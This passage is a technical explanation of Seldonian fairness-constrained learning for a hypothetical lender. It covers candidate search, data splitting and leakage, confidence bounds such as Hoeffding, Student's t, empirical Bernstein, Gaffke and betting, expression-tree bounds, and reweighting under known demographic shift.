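Between these extremes, a user can take candidates from a method that aims at fairness but doesn't guarantee it. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) paired Shifty with FairBatch, which changes how often each group appears in the batches of training data. The researchers assumed that the exact deployment distribution was available to Shifty. The pairing produced fairer models than FairBatch alone, but the paper's own method, which alters the data before training, produced even fairer ones with similar or higher accuracy. The researchers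 attribute this to Shifty choosing among models already trained on the original data. This is a fair criticism of the pairing, but it applies less to a search that aims to pass the test from the start. They also describe Shifty as selecting from several candidate models by their fairness on the deployment data. If several candidates are tested on the same records, the proof above no longer applies without a correction for the number of candidates.

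### Black-box search and gradients

The two-branch score is awkward to minimise because it jumps where the predicted bound crosses zero. Fairness measures add more jumps. An approval rate, for example, changes only when the model changes its decision on some applicant, so a tiny change in the model's weights usually leaves the rate the same.

Black-box methods avoid this difficulty because they need only the score of each model they try. The original Shifty code uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws a batch of models from a normal distribution over the weights, ranks them by score, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones before drawing again. This works for almost any constraint a user can write down, but Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) remark in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* that it takes more time, computing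 power and data than training with gradients. These demands grow with the number of weights, so it is a poor fit for a large neural network. The code in UMass' tutorial uses Powell's method, also black-box, which starts from the ordinary least-squares line and improves the model along one direction at a time.

Gradient methods compute which small change in the weights would lower the loss fastest, which makes them practical for models with many weights. In the constrained version, the algorithm minimises the loss plus λ times the predicted bound. It raises λ while the predicted bound is above zero and lowers it once the bound is below zero, so the user does not have to guess λ. A poor final value can lead to a failed test, but it does not invalidate the guarantee. The algorithm needs a smooth substitute for any measure that moves in jumps, such as the average predicted probability of approval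 in place of the approval rate. The test should still use the decisions that the lender will make, because a model can have equal average probabilities for women and men and still approve them at different rates.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* uses gradient descent to fit a line to 1,000 synthetic points under two constraints, each with δ = 0.1. The mean squared error must be at most 2.0 and at least 1.25. The second constraint is contrived to conflict with the goal of a low error, since the best possible line has an error of 1. After 200 passes over the candidate data, the search settled on a line with an error of 1.56 on that data and about 1.61 on the test data. The reported bounds imply that the test added a margin of about 0.12, so a line would have failed only if its test error were below about 1.37, well under that of the chosen line, or too close to the upper limit of 2.0.

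Thomas and colleagues used gradient descent for their regression algorithms. They describe the search for a candidate model as the most computationally demanding part of the procedure. It caused no trouble in their experiments, but they leave open how to speed it up for very large data sets.

### How much data to hold back

The guarantee holds for any split that the user fixes in advance. The proportions affect only how often the algorithm returns a model and how good that model is. In their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues used 20 per cent of the data for candidate selection and 80 per cent for the test. The default settings in the Seldonian Toolkit run put 400 of the 1,000 points, or 40 per cent, into candidate selection. The Shifty experiments used an even split.

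The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test records, so each added record narrows it less than the one before. Suppose the lender has 10,000 applications. Raising the test part from 5,000 to 8,000 narrows the margin by 21 per cent and leaves 2,000 records for the candidate search. Raising it to 9,000 narrows the margin by only another 6 per cent and leaves 1,000 records for the search.

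If the candidate part is small, the model may be less accurate, which matters more for a neural network than for a simple formula. The Brazilian grade predictions used a linear model with nine exam scores, and 20 per cent of the records still covered about 8,700 students. A small candidate part also makes the prediction of the test result less reliable. The doubled margin depends on the size of D₂, but much of the error in the prediction comes from measuring g on D₁.

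For the lender's 10,000 applications, the search can accept measured gaps of up to about 0.033 with an even split and about 0.043 with a 20 to 80 split. The higher limit gives the search more models to choose from, but a candidate at that limit would pass the test only roughly 77 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for a candidate at the even split's limit. Both figures are lower after allowing for the fact that the search favours models whose gaps look small by chance. An even split is therefore a reasonable start for a complex model, and a larger test part suits a simple model with plenty of data.

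The total number of records can also be misleading, because the margin depends largely on the size of the smaller group. With 5,000 test records, half of them for women, the standard error of the gap in approval rates is about 0.014. If only a tenth are for women, it is about 0.024, the same as for a balanced test set of about 1,800 records.

### How one part leaks into the other

The two parts of a split dataset may not be independent, most often because the same person appears in both. If an applicant who was refused in March applied again in June, a random split may put one application in each part. A flexible model can memorise the application it was trained on and so do unusually well on the other, and its measured unfairness may then be lower than it would be for people it has not seen. The lender should split the data by person, keeping all of each person's applications in the same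 part.

Preprocessing can also leak information from D₂ into the candidate model if analysts do it on the whole file. Before training, they commonly rescale incomes, fill in missing values and drop uninformative columns. Rescaling by an average usually has a tiny effect. Choosing columns is more dangerous, especially if an analyst drops those that produce the largest gap between women and men across the whole file, because that is a search for models that look fair on the test data. The safe practice is to fit every such step on D₁, treat it as part of the model and apply it unchanged to D₂.

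The same goes for a model that somebody trained earlier on the full file. Starting the search from that model lets D₂ influence the choice of candidate. The UMass code instead starts from a least-squares line fitted only to the candidate data. An analyst also uses the test data to make a choice if they look at the gaps in the whole file before settling on a tolerance, or try several splits and keep the one that passes.

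File order also matters because many files are sorted by date or branch, so taking the first 40 per cent for D₁ leaves a test part that represents only recent applicants or certain branches. Shuffling before the split fixes this, provided it keeps related records together.

Finally, records may depend on one another even when no person appears twice. Applications handled by the same loan officer or from the same household tend to have similar details and outcomes. Putting each cluster entirely in D₁ or D₂ keeps the two sets independent, but the records within D₂ are still related and carry less information than the same number of independent records. If 2,500 test records come in clusters of ten, and the values that the test averages have a correlation of 0.1 within a cluster, they carry only as much information as about 1,300 independent records. A test that treats all 2,500 as independent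 will use too narrow a margin, and unfair models will pass more often than δ allows.

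## Computing a high-confidence upper bound on unfairness

The lender can count how many women in its test data the model approves, but the constraint concerns all the women who might apply. The safety test therefore uses a number that is very likely to be at least as large as the true unfairness. To calculate it, the test bounds the approval rates for women and men separately, then combines the bounds.

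### A bound for one average

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent measurements with the same mean μ, all known to lie between a and b, and let Z̄ be their average. For the women's approval rate, Zᵢ is 1 if the model approves the i-th woman and 0 if it refuses her, so a = 0, b = 1 and μ is the true rate.

The danger is a sample whose average falls well short of μ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a shortfall of r or more. The proof has four steps:

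1. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Applied to exp(hn(μ − Z̄)), for any h > 0, it gives Pr(μ − Z̄ ≥ r) ≤ E[exp(hn(μ − Z̄))] / exp(hnr).
2. Because the measurements are independent, the expected value on the right is a product of n factors, E[exp(h(μ − Zᵢ))]. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most exp(h²(b − a)²/8), whatever the distribution between a and b.
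3. The limit is therefore exp(−hnr + nh²(b − a)²/8). It is smallest at h = 4r/(b − a)², where it equals exp(−2nr²/(b − a)²).
4. Set this equal to δ and solve for r.

The result is an upper bound that holds for every sample size:

Pr( μ ≤ Z̄ + (b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the measurements are independent and that the user knows their range. The wider the range, the more data the bound requires. If grades and predictions both run from 0 to 4, a prediction error can be anything from −4 to 4, so b − a is 8. With a tolerance of 0.05 grade points and δ = 0.05 shared among four one-sided bounds, a university would need about 224,000 students of each sex for even a model with no measured gap to pass, but the Brazilian file has only 43,303 students in total.

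Student's t bound replaces the range with the spread that the sample shows:

U = Z̄ + (s/√n) × t₁₋δ,ₙ₋₁

Here s is the sample standard deviation (with n − 1 in the denominator), and t₁₋δ,ₙ₋₁ is the value that a Student's t variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − δ. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, offer both bounds in a Seldonian algorithm that limits a model's later effects on people, such as their savings two years after a loan decision. They note that the t bound is exact only if the sum of the measurements is normally distributed. Researchers often use it anyway. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, also describe both bounds and use the t bound in their experiments.

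Suppose the lender's test file holds 4,000 women, the model approves 46 per cent of them, and the bound may fail with probability 0.0125. Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.0234 to the sample rate and the t bound adds 0.0177. The t bound adds less because it treats the sample rate as normally distributed, which requires a margin of only 2.24 standard errors, whereas Hoeffding's margin is equivalent to 2.96. Measuring the spread gains almost nothing here, because a yes/no measurement has its largest possible standard deviation, 0.5, when the rate is one half, and 46 per cent is close to that.

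### When the t bound fails

Suppose a model makes a certain error on 1 per cent of women, and the test file contains 100 women. The chance that it makes the error on none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Every measurement is then 0, so the sample standard deviation and the t upper bound are also 0. The bound is therefore too low 37 per cent of the time, when it should be too low at most 1.25 per cent of the time.

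More data reduces the problem, but much of it can remain. With 4,000 women and the same 1 per cent rate, the file should contain about 40 errors. The t bound still falls below the true rate if the file contains 28 errors or fewer, which has a probability of nearly 3 per cent, more than double the nominal figure. The number of times the rarer outcome occurs is therefore a better guide to whether the t bound is safe than the number of records.

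Skewed values cause the same trouble when the rare values make g larger. If a lender limits the average loss per loan, and a few loans lose everything while most lose nothing, a sample that misses the bad loans underestimates both the average and the spread. Skew in the other direction makes the test more cautious. Weber and colleagues estimate benefits by multiplying each observed benefit by a weight, and a few weights can be very large. If the benefits are never negative, a sample that misses the records with large weights makes the model look less beneficial than it is, so the test tends to reject good models rather than accept bad ones. A lender that reweights old records to describe a new population needs to check which way its values are skewed.

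### Tighter bounds without the normal assumption

An empirical Bernstein bound adapts to the spread and remains valid for any distribution within the known range. For measurements between 0 and 1, Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ:

μ ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

V is the sample variance. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the logarithm contains a 2 because the proof bounds both the mean and the variance, using half of δ for each. The last term shrinks quickly as n grows but is large in small samples. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that this term alone can exceed the whole Hoeffding margin, so that the bound meant to be tighter is wider than Hoeffding's regardless of the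 variance. At δ = 0.0125 this happens with 65 records or fewer.

The table compares the margins that four bounds, each with a failure probability of 0.0125, add to the sample rate. Gaffke's bound, in the last row, is one of the newer bounds with a finite-sample guarantee.

| Bound | Rate 46%, 4,000 records | Rate 46%, 400 records | Rate 1%, 4,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.0234 | 0.0740 | 0.0234 |
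| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0281 | 0.1092 | 0.0080 |
| Student's t | 0.0177 | 0.0561 | 0.0035 |
| Gaffke | 0.0178 | 0.0573 | 0.0041 |

With 4,000 records, empirical Bernstein gives a narrower margin than Hoeffding only for rates below about 21 per cent or above about 79 per cent, so it suits rare errors but not the lender's approval rates. The t margin for the 1 per cent rate is the narrowest in its column partly because the resulting bound holds less often than the stated probability.

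Much of the recent progress on bounded data comes from treating a confidence bound as a betting game, an approach Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) developed for this problem in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. To test a candidate value for the women's approval rate, say 50 per cent, the lender imagines a gambler who starts with one pound and goes through the test file, betting at even odds that the next woman will be refused. If the true rate is 50 per cent or more, these bets cannot make money on average, so by Markov's inequality the gambler ends with 80 pounds or more at most one time in 80, which is 1.25 per cent. If the gambler reaches 80 pounds, the lender can rule out 50 per cent. The upper bound is the lowest rate above which the lender can rule out every candidate in this way.

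With 1,840 approvals and 2,160 refusals, a gambler who had decided beforehand to stake 8 per cent of the pot on each bet would turn one pound into about 370,000, so an approval rate of 50 per cent is clearly too high. Even the best fixed stake chosen in hindsight would reach only about 25 pounds against a candidate rate of 48 per cent, with the odds adjusted to match. This is too little to rule out 48 per cent, which the t and Gaffke bounds both exclude.

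Better staking rules close the gap. *STaR-Bets* (2025) recalculates the stakes as the game goes on, aiming to reach the target sum by the last record. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, set each stake according to how close the pot is to the target and how many records remain. They proved that, for independent records from one distribution, the width of their interval approaches the width given by normal theory, while the guarantee still holds for every sample size. In their simulations, their method beat *STaR-Bets* for every distribution they tried once the sample was large enough. It also stays valid for some dependent data, as long as each measurement has the same expected value given the ones before it. The result depends on the order of the records, so the lender must fix that order before looking at them. The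 version that gives the narrowest intervals also uses a random number, which the lender must fix in advance too.

Gaffke's bound doesn't depend on the order of the records. It adds one imaginary record with the highest possible value to the n real ones, then takes a weighted average using random weights that add up to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely. The upper bound is the value that this average stays below with probability 1 − δ. Norbert Gaffke proposed the underlying test in 2005 without proving that it always works. Nikos Vlassis and Philip Thomas, the first author of the *Science* paper on Seldonian algorithms, recently supplied the proof, which requires independent measurements. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues showed in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) that the width also approaches the normal-theory width, and found the interval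 the shortest of those they simulated. They also proved that other valid intervals can improve on it for some samples, but the improvements are too small to matter much in practice. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides free software for it in Python and R and on a web page.

For yes/no data, Gaffke's endpoints are the same as those of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If the model approves k of n women, the upper bound is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For the lender, this gives a margin of 0.0178, compared with 0.0177 for the t bound, so a strict guarantee barely widens the margin. With no errors among 100 women, where the t bound was 0, the exact bound is 4.3 per cent. There is little reason to accept the t bound's approximation for a simple rate. For other bounded measurements, the case for a strict bound is nearly as strong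 when data are plentiful. The thirtyfold difference in records between the strict and approximate algorithms in the 2019 hiring example is probably due largely to the bounds used at the time.

### From single rates to a whole formula

The lender's constraint, |PR(f) − PR(m)| − 0.08, contains two unknown rates, and other constraints contain more. In *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) handle any such formula with one general method. Their algorithm, RobinHood, learns from records of past decisions which action to take for each person. It lets users write their own definitions of fairness, so it cannot rely on a separate proof for each one.

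The method first parses the formula into an expression tree. The unknown rates and the constants are the leaves, and each operation, such as subtraction or absolute value, is a node that joins the branches below it. Seldonian ML's loan tutorial likewise builds one tree for each constraint. The algorithm then computes a confidence interval for every unknown rate and works upwards, turning the intervals below each node into an interval for the node itself. With [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂] as the intervals for two branches, the rules are:

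- Sum: [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂].
- Difference: [l₁ − u₂, u₁ − l₂].
- Product: from the smallest to the largest of l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂ and u₁u₂.
- Reciprocal of the first branch: [1/u₁, 1/l₁], if the interval does not contain zero.
- Absolute value of the first branch: from 0 to the larger of |l₁| and |u₁| if the interval contains zero, and otherwise from the smaller to the larger of the two.
- Maximum: [max(l₁, l₂), max(u₁, u₂)].

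If the women's rate and the men's rate both lie in their intervals, their difference must lie in the interval these rules give for it. The same holds at every step up to the top of the tree, so the final interval can fail to contain the true value only if at least one of the leaf intervals does.

The union bound limits that risk, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are related. Two rates need four one-sided bounds, a lower and an upper one for each rate. If each bound fails with probability at most 0.05/4 = 0.0125, all four hold with probability at least 95 per cent.

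Splitting δ among more bounds widens each margin only slightly, because Hoeffding's margin depends on δ through the square root of a logarithm. Equalized odds involves four rates instead of two, and so eight one-sided bounds instead of four, but halving each share of δ widens each margin by only 8 per cent. Adding up the margins of all four rates loosens the bound on unfairness more.

### The loan test with 8,000 applicants and with 800

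Suppose that the test file contains 4,000 women and 4,000 men, and that the sample approval rates happen to equal the true ones, 0.46 and 0.488. The calculation with each bound runs as follows:

| Step | Hoeffding | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for each rate | 0.0234 | 0.0177 |
| Women's approval rate | 0.437 to 0.483 | 0.442 to 0.478 |
| Men's approval rate | 0.465 to 0.511 | 0.470 to 0.506 |
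| Women's rate minus men's | −0.075 to 0.019 | −0.063 to 0.007 |
| Absolute value | 0 to 0.075 | 0 to 0.063 |
| Upper bound on g, after subtracting 0.08 | −0.005 | −0.017 |

Both upper bounds on g are below zero, so the model passes with either one. It also passes with Gaffke's bound, which gives a largest gap of 0.064, but it would fail with empirical Bernstein, which gives 0.084 on the same records. The lender therefore has to choose its bound before it runs the test. If it tried all four and used whichever one let the model pass, the probability of returning an unfair model could exceed δ.

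Now suppose the file has only 400 women and 400 men, with the same approval rates as before, up to rounding. Every margin is about √10, or 3.2, times as wide. The upper bound on the gap becomes 0.176 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.140 with the t bound, so the test fails and the lender gets No Solution Found. The model's true gap is still 0.028, and the test fails only because 800 records are too few to rule out a gap above 0.08.

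With Hoeffding's inequality, the lender could have predicted this result before training a model. The two margins add up to 0.148, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.08, so even a model with a measured gap of zero would fail. Under this inequality, no model can pass with fewer than about 1,370 applicants of each sex. The t and Gaffke bounds are narrower for extreme rates, so a model that approved almost everybody or almost nobody could still pass with 800 records. A search on scarce data may favour such models, so the lender should check for them before relying on a pass.

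### Why the tree gives a wider bound than necessary

The bound computed from the tree allows for the worst case in every leaf at once. The value of 0.075 comes from placing the men's true rate at the top of its interval and the women's at the bottom. Two separate samples rarely both have errors that large in those directions.

Bounding the gap as a single quantity avoids this. The difference between the two sample rates has a standard error of about 0.011. If the lender allows a 0.025 probability of error in each direction, a normal-theory margin is 0.022 and the upper bound on the gap is 0.050, compared with 0.063 from the t bound and the tree. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for differences gives 0.058 without assuming normality. In this example, using the tree loosens the bound more than avoiding the normal assumption does. The interface that Thomas and colleagues built for classification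 allows the direct approach, because users can include any statistic for which they can supply unbiased estimates. The lender could pair each woman's record with a man's and enter the difference in approvals as a single leaf.

The bound can be looser when the same rate appears twice in a formula. Suppose a user divides the gap by the sum of the two rates. With the Hoeffding intervals above, the tree divides the largest possible gap, 0.075, by the smallest possible sum, 0.901, and gets 0.083. But the gap is largest when the women's rate is 0.437 and the men's is 0.511, and the sum is then 0.948, so the true maximum is 0.079. With a limit of 0.08 on this measure, the tree would reject a model that meets the limit under the same intervals. The bound is still valid, because the tree considers every possible combination along with some impossible ones. The bound can also be loose when rates are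 measured on the same people, because their errors may partly cancel but the tree adds them.

Even splitting δ four ways is stricter than a simple gap requires, because a fixed model's true gap runs in only one direction. If the model favours men, the upper bound on the gap can be too low only if the men's upper limit is too low or the women's lower limit is too high. The other two limits add no risk, so the lender could allow each of the four an error probability of 0.025 instead of 0.0125. The bound would then fall to 0.071 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.059 with the t bound.

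How an implementation divides δ is worth checking. The pseudocode of Metevier and colleagues divides δ by the number of rates, then uses the whole share at each end of every interval. That is sound for a gap between two groups, for the reason just given, but the union bound does not justify it for every formula. Take 0.05 − |A − B|, an unusual rule requiring the approval rates A and B of two groups to differ by at least 5 percentage points. If the true rates are equal, the model breaks the rule, but it can still pass if the interval for A lies far enough above or below the interval for B. An error in any of the four limits could contribute to such a pass. Each limit may be wrong with probability δ/2, so the union bound guarantees only that the probability of a wrong pass is at most 2δ. Dividing δ by the number of endpoints is always safe.

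*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's black-box search and high-probability guarantee make it hard to use on large, high-dimensional data and may force severe trade-offs between performance and fairness. The objection about dimensions applies to the search rather than the bound, since the margin for an approval rate doesn't depend on how many features the model uses. The objection about trade-offs is stronger, because a wide bound makes the search favour models with much smaller gaps than the user asked for. Bounding the gap directly would recover some of the lost performance.

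### Ratios with small denominators

The 80 per cent rule uses the ratio of approval rates. For the 8,000 loan applicants, the Hoeffding intervals give a lower bound of 0.437/0.511 = 0.85 on the women's approval rate divided by the men's, and 0.465/0.483 = 0.96 on the inverse ratio. Both bounds exceed 0.8, so the model passes. With 800 applicants, the first bound falls to 0.69 and the model fails.

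Dividing one selection rate by another gives poor bounds when the positive outcome is rare. Suppose a model selects 1 per cent of women and 1.2 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.83. With 4,000 women and 4,000 men, Hoeffding's margin of 0.0234 is larger than either rate, so both intervals include zero. The reciprocal of a rate that might be zero has no upper limit, so RobinHood's procedure treats it as undefined and the test cannot certify the model. The exact bounds exclude zero but guarantee only that the ratio is at least about 0.41, which is of little use to someone who needs at least 0.8.

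A user can avoid the undefined case by rewriting the rule without division. For positive rates, a ratio of at least 0.8 in both directions means that 0.8 × PR(m) − PR(f) and 0.8 × PR(f) − PR(m) are both at most zero. The user can bound each expression directly as the average of a single quantity. The user still needs enough data, however. If the rates are 1 per cent for women and 1.2 per cent for men, the women's rate is only 0.0004 above 0.8 times the men's, and a sample of 8,000 people is too small to measure rates that precisely.

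### How many records the test needs

A model passes when the margins fit into the room between its measured gap and the tolerance. Write d for the gap and ε for the tolerance. With groups of equal size and δ split four ways, Hoeffding's inequality requires this many people in each group:

n ≥ 2 ln(4/δ) / (ε − d)²

Halving the room ε − d therefore quadruples the number of records. For the lender's model, with d = 0.028 and δ = 0.05, the approximate requirements are:

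| Tolerance | Room above the gap | Each sex, Hoeffding | Each sex, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.072 | 1,700 | 970 |
| 0.08 | 0.052 | 3,200 | 1,900 |
| 0.06 | 0.032 | 8,600 | 4,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 18,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.012 | 61,000 | 35,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.002 | 2.2 million | 1.3 million |

A tolerance of 0.03 is only slightly stricter than 0.04, but it is barely above this model's gap. In practice, the algorithm would search for a model with a smaller gap, probably at some loss of accuracy, instead of relying on data from millions of applicants.

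These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the sample gap equals the true gap. The sample gap will be larger about half the time, so a lender with exactly the number of applicants in the table would pass only about half the time. At a tolerance of 0.08, a lender using the t bound needs about 3,700 applicants of each sex, instead of 1,900, to pass 90 per cent of the time. With the file of 4,000 of each, this model would pass about 93 per cent of the time using the t bound and about 68 per cent using Hoeffding's inequality.

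The number of test records needed also grows as one group's share of the file shrinks. The next table gives the total at a tolerance of 0.08, again assuming that the sample rates equal the true rates.

| Women's share of the file | Total records, Hoeffding | Total records, Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,500 | 3,700 |
| 25% | 8,100 | 4,600 |
| 10% | 14,400 | 8,200 |
| 5% | 24,500 | 14,000 |
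| 1% | 98,000 | 56,000 |

When women make up 1 per cent of the records, the Hoeffding column shows that about 980 women are needed, compared with 3,200 when the groups are equal in size. The men's rate is estimated so precisely at that share that nearly all of the available margin can go to the women's rate. But with 500 women, Hoeffding's margin for the women's rate alone is 0.066, more than the 0.052 available, so the model would fail however many men the lender added.

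Constraints on error rates need still larger files, because they use only some of each group's records. Predictive equality uses only the applicants who would not repay. If they make up 5 per cent of applicants, a file with 4,000 women contains about 200 of them, and Hoeffding's margin for their error rate is 0.105. A lender with enough data to limit the gap in approvals to 8 percentage points may have far too little to do the same for the gap in errors.

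## Adjusting the test for a known change in group proportions

The lender's model passed its test on 8,000 past applications, but that result applies to a population in which 80 per cent of applicants live in a city. Suppose the lender now opens rural branches and knows that the share of city applicants will fall to 30 per cent. The new branches have no applications yet, so the lender cannot repeat the test on fresh data.

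Giguere and colleagues call this situation "known demographic shift." The user of their Shifty algorithm supplies the future share of each group of T. The algorithm then tests the candidate on the old records, giving more weight to groups that will grow and less to groups that will shrink.

### Why weighted old records describe the new population

As before, H is the measurement being averaged (here 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal), and ξ is the condition that selects the records (here that the applicant is a woman). Write H′, ξ′ and T′ for the same things in the deployment population. The lender needs E[H′ | ξ′], the future approval rate for women, but has data only on H, ξ and T. The importance weight for group t is:

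φ(t) = Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) / Pr(T = t | ξ)

For rural women, this is the rural share of future women applicants divided by the rural share of past ones. Theorem 1 of Giguere and colleagues states that the weighted training average equals the deployment average:

E[φ(T)H | ξ] = E[H′ | ξ′]

The proof starts from the deployment average and takes four steps:

1. Split the average by group: E[H′ | ξ′] = Σₜ E[H′ | ξ′, T′ = t] Pr(T′ = t | ξ′). This is true of any population.
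2. Replace E[H′ | ξ′, T′ = t] with E[H | ξ, T = t]. This step uses the second condition of demographic shift, that everything else keeps its distribution within each group. The model must also stay the same.
3. Multiply and divide each term by Pr(T = t | ξ). The sum becomes Σₜ E[H | ξ, T = t] φ(t) Pr(T = t | ξ). This step requires Pr(T = t | ξ) to be above zero.
4. The weight is constant within a group, so the sum is the training average of φ(T)H among records that meet ξ, which is E[φ(T)H | ξ].

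The numerator of the weight still refers to the deployment population. Bayes' theorem, with a second use of the same condition to replace Pr(ξ′ | T′ = t) with Pr(ξ | T = t), turns it into quantities that the lender can obtain:

Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) = Pr(ξ | T = t) Pr(T′ = t) / Σᵤ Pr(ξ | T = u) Pr(T′ = u)

The user supplies the future group proportions Pr(T′ = t), and everything else the test needs comes from past records. The proof does not depend on the first condition, that the proportions differ. If they stay the same, every weight is 1 and the test is the ordinary one.

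The theorem as printed assumes that Pr(T = t) ≥ 0 for every group, which is true of any probability. The third step needs a stronger assumption, because no weight can make up for a group with no past records. If the lender also planned to accept applications from abroad for the first time, it would have no records of such applications to reweight. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) states the right condition for a related problem, in which the frequencies of the outcomes change instead of those of the groups: any outcome that can occur in deployment must have a positive probability in training.

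### Calculating the weights

Applying Bayes' theorem to the denominator as well gives a simpler form:

φ(t) = [Pr(T′ = t) / Pr(T = t)] × [Pr(ξ) / Pr(ξ′)]

The first factor is the group's new share divided by its old share. The second is the same for every group and corrects for any change in how common ξ is. In the loan example, women make up the same fraction of city and rural applicants, so the second factor is 1. The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for city applicants and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for rural ones.

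Leaving out the second factor can cause a large error when the constraint concerns mistakes instead of approvals. Suppose that women make up half the applicants in both places, and that 4 per cent of city women and 10 per cent of rural women would not repay. If ξ is "a woman who would not repay", it covers 2.6 per cent of all applicants before the expansion and 4.1 per cent afterwards. The correct weights are about 0.24 for city women and 2.22 for rural women. Without the second factor, the weights would be 0.375 and 3.5, which would overstate the women's false-approval rate by 58 per cent. The correct weights average 1 over the training population that meets ξ, so an average far from 1 among the training records that meet ξ suggests that the factor was left out.

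Weighting has no effect on demographic parity when T and S are the same attribute. If ξ is "the applicant is a woman" and T is sex, everyone who meets ξ belongs to the same group of T before and after the change, so the weight is 1. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) defines demographic shift as a change in the proportions of the sensitive attribute itself, such as the share of women. The lender needs the broader definition from Giguere and colleagues, which lets T differ from S.

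### The loan model after the expansion

| | City | Rural | Overall, 80% city | Overall, 30% city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.375 | 3.5 | | |
| Women's approval rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.460 | 0.360 |
| Men's approval rate | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.488 | 0.458 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.14 | 0.028 | 0.098 |

The gap more than triples and now exceeds the tolerance of 0.08, so the model that passed the ordinary test is unfair in the new population.

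Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that under this kind of shift, the overall rate of positive predictions changes linearly with one group's share. Here both approval rates do so, and the gap between them is 0.14 times the rural share. The model becomes unfair once that share exceeds about 57 per cent.

The lender can find the new rates from its old test file. Suppose again that the sample rates equal the true ones. The file has 4,000 women. Of the 3,200 who live in a city, 1,600 get approval, and each approval has a weight of 0.375, for a total of 600. Of the 800 rural women, 240 get approval, and each approval has a weight of 3.5, for a total of 840. The weighted average is (600 + 840)/4,000 = 0.36, the rate in the table.

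Shifty's test puts a confidence bound on this average. It treats the weighted values φ(T)H as the data and applies the same t formula as before, with a failure probability of 0.0125 for each of the four limits:

| Step | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.360 | 0.458 |
| Standard deviation of weighted values | 0.813 | 0.962 |
| Margin | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| Interval | 0.331 to 0.389 | 0.424 to 0.492 |

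The largest gap consistent with both intervals is 0.492 − 0.331 = 0.161. Subtracting the tolerance gives an upper bound on g of 0.081, so the test fails and the algorithm returns No Solution Found. More data would not help this model pass, because its true gap exceeds the tolerance.

### The price in data

The weighted margins are wider than the ordinary test's 0.018 because a small part of the file represents most of the future population. Rural applicants will make up 70 per cent of future applicants, but only 800 of the 4,000 women in the file are rural.

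A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which estimates how many unweighted records would be as informative as the weighted ones. For weights w₁, …, wₙ, it is (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². The lender's 4,000 records of each sex have an effective size of about 1,560. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) describes a simulation with a far greater loss, in which 10,000 weighted records had an effective size of about 4.9 because one record carried 43 per cent of the weight.

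The formula is only a rule of thumb. Owen derives it for fixed weights and measurements with equal variance, then notes that in practice the measurements are linked to the weights. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the derivation rests on so many approximations that it is hard to consider the formula even a reasonable estimate. One of their objections is that it does not account for the quantity being averaged, so the same weights can work well for one average and be disastrous for another. The loan example shows this mildly. Women and men have identical weights, but the weighted average for women is about as precise as an average of 1,390 fresh applications from the new population, compared with only 1,070 for men.

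A model that is fair in the new population also becomes harder to certify. If its gap after the expansion were 0.028 and the margins were like those above, its upper bound would be about 0.091 and it would fail. If the sample rates equaled the true ones, it would need about 5,900 applicants of each sex to pass, compared with 1,900 before the change.

The loss was much greater in one shift that Giguere and colleagues simulated with the Brazilian student data, in which one racial group's share rose from 0.6 per cent to 30 per cent. If ξ is independent of race, each student in that group gets a weight of 50. Giguere and colleagues do not report an effective sample size, but the formula gives one about 15.5 times smaller than the actual sample for the proportions they list. If the 43,303 records were split evenly, the test part would have an effective size of about 1,400, and about 130 students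 would represent 30 per cent of the future population.

Such large weights also make the t bound less reliable. A test file of 500 women has a 5 per cent chance of containing none from a group that makes up 0.6 per cent of the population. If it contains none, the weighted average leaves out 30 per cent of the future population with no warning, and the estimated rate will usually be far too low. Anyone using the method should therefore count the records in each group of T before running the test.

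### Narrower and stricter alternatives

The weighted average depends partly on how many rural women happen to be in the file, a source of error the lender can avoid. If the file has 840 rural women instead of 800, more records have a weight of 3.5 and the average rises, although the model has not changed. The lender already knows that 70 per cent of future women applicants will be rural, so it can estimate the approval rate separately for city and rural women and combine the two as 0.3 × city rate + 0.7 × rural rate. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification.

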